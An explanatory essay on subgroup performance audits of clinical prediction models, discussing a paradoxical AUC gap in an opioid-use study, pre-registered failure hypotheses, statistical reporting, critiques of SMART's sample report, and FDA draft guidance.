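*Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (Ladhania, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical model that appeared to do better on a minority with few patients in the training data, where researchers usually expect a model to do worse. The model predicts which surgical patients in Michigan will still be filling opioid prescriptions months after surgery. Of the 24,040 patients in the study, 89% were White and fewer than 5% were Black. The model's AUC was 0.93 for Black patients and 0.86 for White patients (p = 0.004). A second model, for patients who hadn't recently taken opioids, had an AUC of 0.71 for Black patients and 0.59 for White patients, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.075).

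The team suspected that the two groups differed in ways that affect the AUC. It matched each Black patient in the test data with one or two White patients who had a similar *propensity score*, which here estimates from a patient's other characteristics how likely the patient is to be Black. These characteristics included age, pain and other illnesses. The first model's results were:

| White patients included | AUC for White patients (95% interval) | AUC for Black patients | Gap |
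|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.86 (0.85–0.88) | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| One match for each Black patient | 0.88 (0.83–0.94) | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Two matches for each Black patient | 0.89 (0.86–0.93) | 0.93 | 0.04 |

Ladhania and colleagues conclude that patient characteristics explain much of the gap. The likely reason is that the Black patients varied more in risk, which raises the AUC because a larger share of patient pairs is easy to rank. The higher AUC doesn't necessarily mean that the model predicts those patients' risk any better.

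The matching supports this account only weakly. By these figures, it removed between 30% and 45% of the gap. The gap was no longer statistically significant, but matching discards most of the White patients, which makes any gap harder to detect. With one match each, the interval runs from 0.83 to 0.94, so the data are consistent with the gap disappearing completely or not shrinking at all.

The AUC and most other measures favoured Black patients, but specificity was lower for them, meaning that the model raised more false alarms among those who did not go on to use opioids persistently. A researcher could therefore have made the model look better or worse for Black patients by choosing which score to report.

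Prior belief can also shape the explanation. Ladhania and colleagues interpret the higher AUC as a possible sign of *upstream bias*, meaning unfairness that enters the data before anyone trains a model, for example through unequal access to care. But researchers usually interpret a lower AUC the same way. If both results count as evidence of unfairness, the AUC alone can't test for it. Matching can show that recorded characteristics account for a gap, but not whether unfair treatment caused the patients to differ. The team accepts this and describes its results as consistent with upstream bias, not proof of it.

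The team looked further because the result surprised them. A lower AUC for Black patients would have matched expectations, and many researchers might have published it without matching. Ladhania and colleagues recommend a matched analysis whenever someone compares AUCs between groups, which would give expected and unexpected results the same scrutiny. They also cite a study of models that predict kidney injury, however, in which matching did not reduce the difference between men and women, so the recorded characteristics were not enough to explain it.

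### Deciding before looking

An auditor who writes down the age cut-off for "elderly patients" before seeing any errors in the test data can't keep moving it until a gap appears. The written plan should also state which group the auditor expects the model to do worse on, the score used to measure this, and the smallest gap that matters. If the audit is also meant to explain the gap, the plan should include a further prediction that follows from the explanation. For example, if the model does worse on elderly patients because they have more illnesses, the gap should shrink among patients with the same number of illnesses.

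The plan should state the number of hypotheses, and the auditor should test all of them. Otherwise a team may test the group it suspects most, find a gap and stop, without learning that the model does worse on another group. Including a few groups that nobody suspects also helps. If the model fails on these as often as on the suspected groups, the team's suspicions aren't a useful guide.

A cut-off fixed in advance can be badly placed, though. In a group of 300 patients aged 72 or over, 60 might be over 85. If the model is wrong about 30% of those 60 and 10% of everyone else, its error rate for the whole group is 14%. The 20-point gap for patients over 85 then appears as a 4-point gap for patients aged 72 or over. With enough patients, the auditor can avoid this by finding the cut-off on a discovery set and testing it on a separate holdout set.

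### Adding a search that doesn't depend on suspicions

None of these precautions helps an auditor find a group that nobody has proposed. To reduce the risk of missing one, the auditor can also run a search such as SliceLine or DivExplorer on the discovery set, then test its top-ranked groups on the holdout set together with the handwritten hypotheses.

The extra tests make a gap only a little harder to detect. Suppose the hospital with 2,000 test patients adds ten groups from a search to its ten hypotheses. After a Bonferroni correction, its chance of detecting the same gap as before (error rates of 18% and 8.6%) falls from about 57% to 51% for a group of 90, and from about 96% to 95% for a group of 300. The added groups give the auditor a chance of finding failures that nobody suspected.

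Searching the data for failing groups also starts from assumptions. People choose the columns, as they did for AFISP's 91 features, or the embedding that determines which images count as similar. They also choose the score and the minimum group size. Rauba and colleagues add that many search methods are built on the assumption that a failing group exists, and so return groups even from random data. When the output is a set of images, people still have to decide what the images have in common, and they often disagree.

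Yang and colleagues also object that a search can only examine the data it is given. Existing datasets are often incomplete, and a team building a new product on a language model may not have a dataset. A person can still think of situations the product will face and write test cases for them.

A search relies on different assumptions from a list of suspicions. It applies the same score to every group it can examine, whether or not anyone expects the model to fail there. But its settings can exclude a group that people have good reason to ask about. Black patients made up 4.9% of the opioid study, so a search would have left them out if it had used the 5% minimum group size that Pastor and colleagues used on census data.

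## How should tested hypotheses be reported?

Suppose an auditor reports only that a model underperforms on older patients, with a p-value of 0.01. That is fairly good evidence if the auditor tested one hypothesis, but almost none if this was the strongest result from a search over 200 groups. The reader also can't tell who counts as older, how large the gap is, or whether the auditor chose the age cut-off after seeing the errors.

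### Two complete records

Say the hospital with 2,000 test patients uses its model to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. It tests ten hypotheses, and decides beforehand that a gap of less than five percentage points wouldn't change how its doctors use the model. These are invented records for two of the ten:

| | Older patients | Dialysis patients |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The model makes more errors on older patients than on everyone else | The model makes more errors on dialysis patients than on everyone else |
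| Proposed by | A specialist in care of the elderly, on 2 March, before anyone had seen the model's errors | A language model, on 2 March, from the column names alone |
| Justification | Older lungs often have scars that can look like pneumonia | Dialysis patients often have fluid in the lungs, which can look like pneumonia |
| Membership rule | Aged 75 or over on the day of the X-ray | At least one dialysis session in the previous 30 days |
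| Group size | 300 of 2,000 patients | 30 of 2,000 patients |
| Error rate | 18.0% (54 errors), against 8.6% for everyone else | 16.7% (5 errors), against 9.9% for everyone else |
| Gap (95% interval) | 9.4 points (4.9 to 14.0) | 6.8 points (−7 to 20) |
| Hypotheses tested | Ten, so the p-value must be below 0.005 | Ten, so the p-value must be below 0.005 |
| p-value | Below 0.000001 | 0.22 |
| Data split | Nobody used these 2,000 patients to train the model or to choose the rule | Nobody used these 2,000 patients to train the model or to choose the rule |
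| Verdict | Supported | Not supported: too few patients to tell |

The name and date show whether the hypothesis came before the errors, and so whether the result is a test or only a lead. If a language model proposed the group, the record should also give the model's version and the prompt, because the prompt's wording can affect the whole list of proposed groups. The record includes the justification so that readers can judge it, but "supported" applies only to the gap, since nobody at this hospital has checked whether scars cause the errors.

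Raw counts let readers redo the arithmetic, for instance with a different comparison group. A reader who wants intervals that hold for all ten hypotheses together can widen the one for older patients to about 2.9 to 15.9 points. The gap is still clearly above zero, but it could be smaller than the five points the hospital cares about.

The record should describe the data split in more detail than "training" and "test". Petrick and colleagues warn that images of the same patient resemble each other, so all of a patient's images should go into the same set. Patients from the same hospital also resemble each other more than they resemble patients from elsewhere, so the record should name the hospitals that supplied each set.

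### "Not supported" can mean two things

The dialysis group is too small for its result to be reassuring. With a limit of 0.005, the test would detect a true gap as large as the one for older patients less than a quarter of the time.

Another of the ten hypotheses concerns women, who make up half of the patients. The model makes 98 errors on 1,000 women and 102 on 1,000 men, a gap of −0.4 points with an interval from −3.0 to 2.2. This hypothesis isn't supported either, but here the data nearly rule out a gap of five points. A "no" in the verdict column would make the two results look the same, although a doctor can rely on the one for women and should ignore the one for dialysis patients. The auditor can separate them by stating the smallest gap that matters. If the whole interval lies below that gap, the auditor can report that a failure of that size is unlikely. Otherwise, the result is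 inconclusive.

The report should include both kinds of unsupported hypothesis. If the auditor published only the hypotheses that passed, readers couldn't tell how many had failed, and a few chance results would look like a perfect record.

Inconclusive results are also useful to other auditors, who can combine them. Suppose four hospitals each test 30 dialysis patients and all get the figures in the record. No hospital can conclude anything from its own result, but together they have 120 dialysis patients, and the combined interval for the gap runs from just above zero to 13.5 points. Nobody could combine the results if the hospitals published only the hypotheses that passed.

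### The report that SMART writes

SMART's sample report on prostate cancer patients, from Rauba and colleagues, gives a justification, a membership rule and a yes or no for each of five hypotheses, followed by statistics and written recommendations. The main results were:

| Group | Patients | Model's accuracy | p-value | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 75 | 4,915 | 5 points lower | 0.00 | Yes |
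| Low PSA (below 10) | 7,749 | 1 point lower | 0.00 | Yes |
| Conservative management | 1,456 | 9 points lower | 0.00 | Yes |
| More than two other illnesses | 574 | About the same | 0.94 | No |
| Gleason score of 4 | 94 | 9 points higher | 0.14 | No |

SMART's report rightly includes the two unsupported hypotheses, and it gives the group sizes. But it has no intervals or date and doesn't describe the data split. It also doesn't state whether the p-values are corrected or whether the language model proposed more than these five groups.

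SMART also did not define how large a gap must be to matter. The low-PSA group is so large that a difference of about one point was statistically significant. SMART therefore marked the hypothesis as supported and warned doctors that the model is less reliable for these patients, although few doctors would treat a patient differently because of one point.

SMART's differences in accuracy are easy to misread because they are printed without a plus or minus sign. Patients under conservative management and those with a Gleason score of 4 both have a difference of 0.09, and only a separate table shows that the model did worse on the first group and better on the second. The recommendations wrongly list the second group as a weakness.

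The columns labelled "odds ratio" don't contain odds ratios. The odds of a correct prediction are *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy, but SMART's formula uses *p*(1 − *p*). For patients over 75, the result is 1.39. As an odds ratio, this would mean that the model is more accurate on these patients, when it is less accurate.

Even the country the data came from is unclear. Rauba and colleagues present the report as part of their evaluation on American patients, but according to its last recommendation, the training and test data came from the UK. A line about the data split would have settled this. A person should therefore check a report like this one against the statistics before anyone acts on it, and a program could fill in the verdicts and warnings directly from the test results.

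### The summary report of a medical audit

Liu and colleagues recommend a much broader summary report for a medical audit. It contains the documents the auditors collected, their analysis of what could go wrong, the datasets, the test results, the plans for reducing risk and the final decisions. Auditors should also record any lessons that apply to other systems, and tell users about findings that affect patient care.

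A hospital needs most of this, but SMART's report has little of it. A record of a tested hypothesis shows that the model fails on a group, but not how badly a failure would hurt a patient or what the staff will do about it. The auditors also analyse risks before testing, so their analysis can show which groups they already suspected.

However, Liu and colleagues don't specify how to present each result. They don't ask auditors to report an interval, an exact membership rule, the number of groups tested, or which patients they used to find a group and which to check it. Two auditors could follow the procedure correctly and produce reports that nobody could compare. The simplest solution is to add a record for each hypothesis to the section on test results.

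Liu and colleagues also want hospitals to report errors to regulators, including errors that staff caught before anyone was harmed. Another hospital using the same model may not have the same safeguards.

### What guidelines ask for

Researchers who run clinical trials of AI systems can follow two checklists, SPIRIT-AI for the protocol and CONSORT-AI for the published results. Liu and colleagues describe error analysis as a minimum requirement of both, although researchers may instead explain why they didn't do one. Error analysis differs from subgroup testing because a researcher can describe every mistake a model made without giving the error rate for any group, which also requires counting the cases the model got right.

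TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies that develop or test prediction models, comes closer to the record above. Researchers who follow it should report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. These results show the performance gap and its uncertainty, but readers also need to know how many groups the researchers tried.

### The position of the US regulator

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), asks companies that want to sell AI devices to report how a device performs overall and in subgroups of interest. A device that performs badly in a group could be unsafe for those patients, and the FDA may have to consider a narrower use. Subgroup results can also help a company write instructions that warn users about the device's limits, but the FDA adds that a warning may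 not be enough if the risk to a group is significant.

The draft also supports some other items in the record. According to Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, the draft recommends that companies write a statistical plan in advance that covers subgroup analysis, and validate the device on data from different sites than the training data. Companies should also document any difference between the tested and released versions of the model. The agency wants to be sure that nobody adjusted the model after seeing the test data. An auditor should record the version too, since a gap in one version may be absent from the next.

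The public may see less than the agency does. Most decisions to authorise a device come with a public summary. Under the draft, companies should include the demographic make-up of the training and validation data and some measure of statistical confidence, but the list doesn't include performance by subgroup. Companies can choose to add a model card, a short standard description that may cover performance and limitations. A doctor could therefore learn how many older patients were in the test data without learning how well the device worked on them.

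None of this is binding, because "should" in the FDA's guidance documents means that something is recommended, not required, and companies can take another approach if it satisfies the law. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency named finalising it as one of its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The agency also plans to draft advice on generative AI, and in August it published a discussion paper and asked for public comments on devices that use it (FDA, 2026).

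### Registering hypotheses before the test

A date in a record is only as trustworthy as the person who wrote it. Researchers who run clinical trials deal with this by registering their plans publicly before they have results. An auditor could do the same with failure hypotheses:

1. The auditor fills in each record as far as the membership rule, then adds the comparison group, the score, the smallest gap that matters and the version of the model.
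2. The auditor deposits these records with a registry that dates them and doesn't allow later changes. A company that wants to keep them private for now can publish a *hash* instead, a short code calculated from the file. Any change to the file would produce a different code, so the company can later prove that it didn't rewrite the hypotheses.
3. Someone else holds the correct diagnoses for the test patients and releases them only after the deposit.
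4. The auditor tests every registered hypothesis and completes every record, including those that fail. If a rule had to change, the auditor reports both versions and the reason. Any group the auditor notices along the way goes into a separate list of leads.

The third step is easy to overlook. An auditor who already has the diagnoses could test 100 groups in private, register the five with the worst results and then "confirm" them on the same patients. The registry would show five hypotheses, all confirmed. An auditor could also register several lists and publish only the best one, so the registry should show readers everything the auditor has deposited for the same model.

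Language models make it easy to register a very long list of hypotheses, but each extra hypothesis makes the correction for multiple testing stricter. The hospital therefore has a good reason to register only the hypotheses it takes seriously.

The auditor can also register groups that a search finds in a discovery set, before testing them on the holdout set. Each record would name the search tool as the proposer and give its settings and the number of groups it examined.

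The auditor can also register what will happen after each verdict. Liu and colleagues describe *hard stop thresholds*, minimum levels of performance that everyone involved can agree on in advance. If a device falls below one, the hospital stops using it immediately. The hospital with the pneumonia model could also decide in advance that a radiologist will read every X-ray from a group with a supported gap, and that it will collect data from more patients if a result is inconclusive. It would then have to look for more dialysis patients instead of recording their inconclusive result as a pass.
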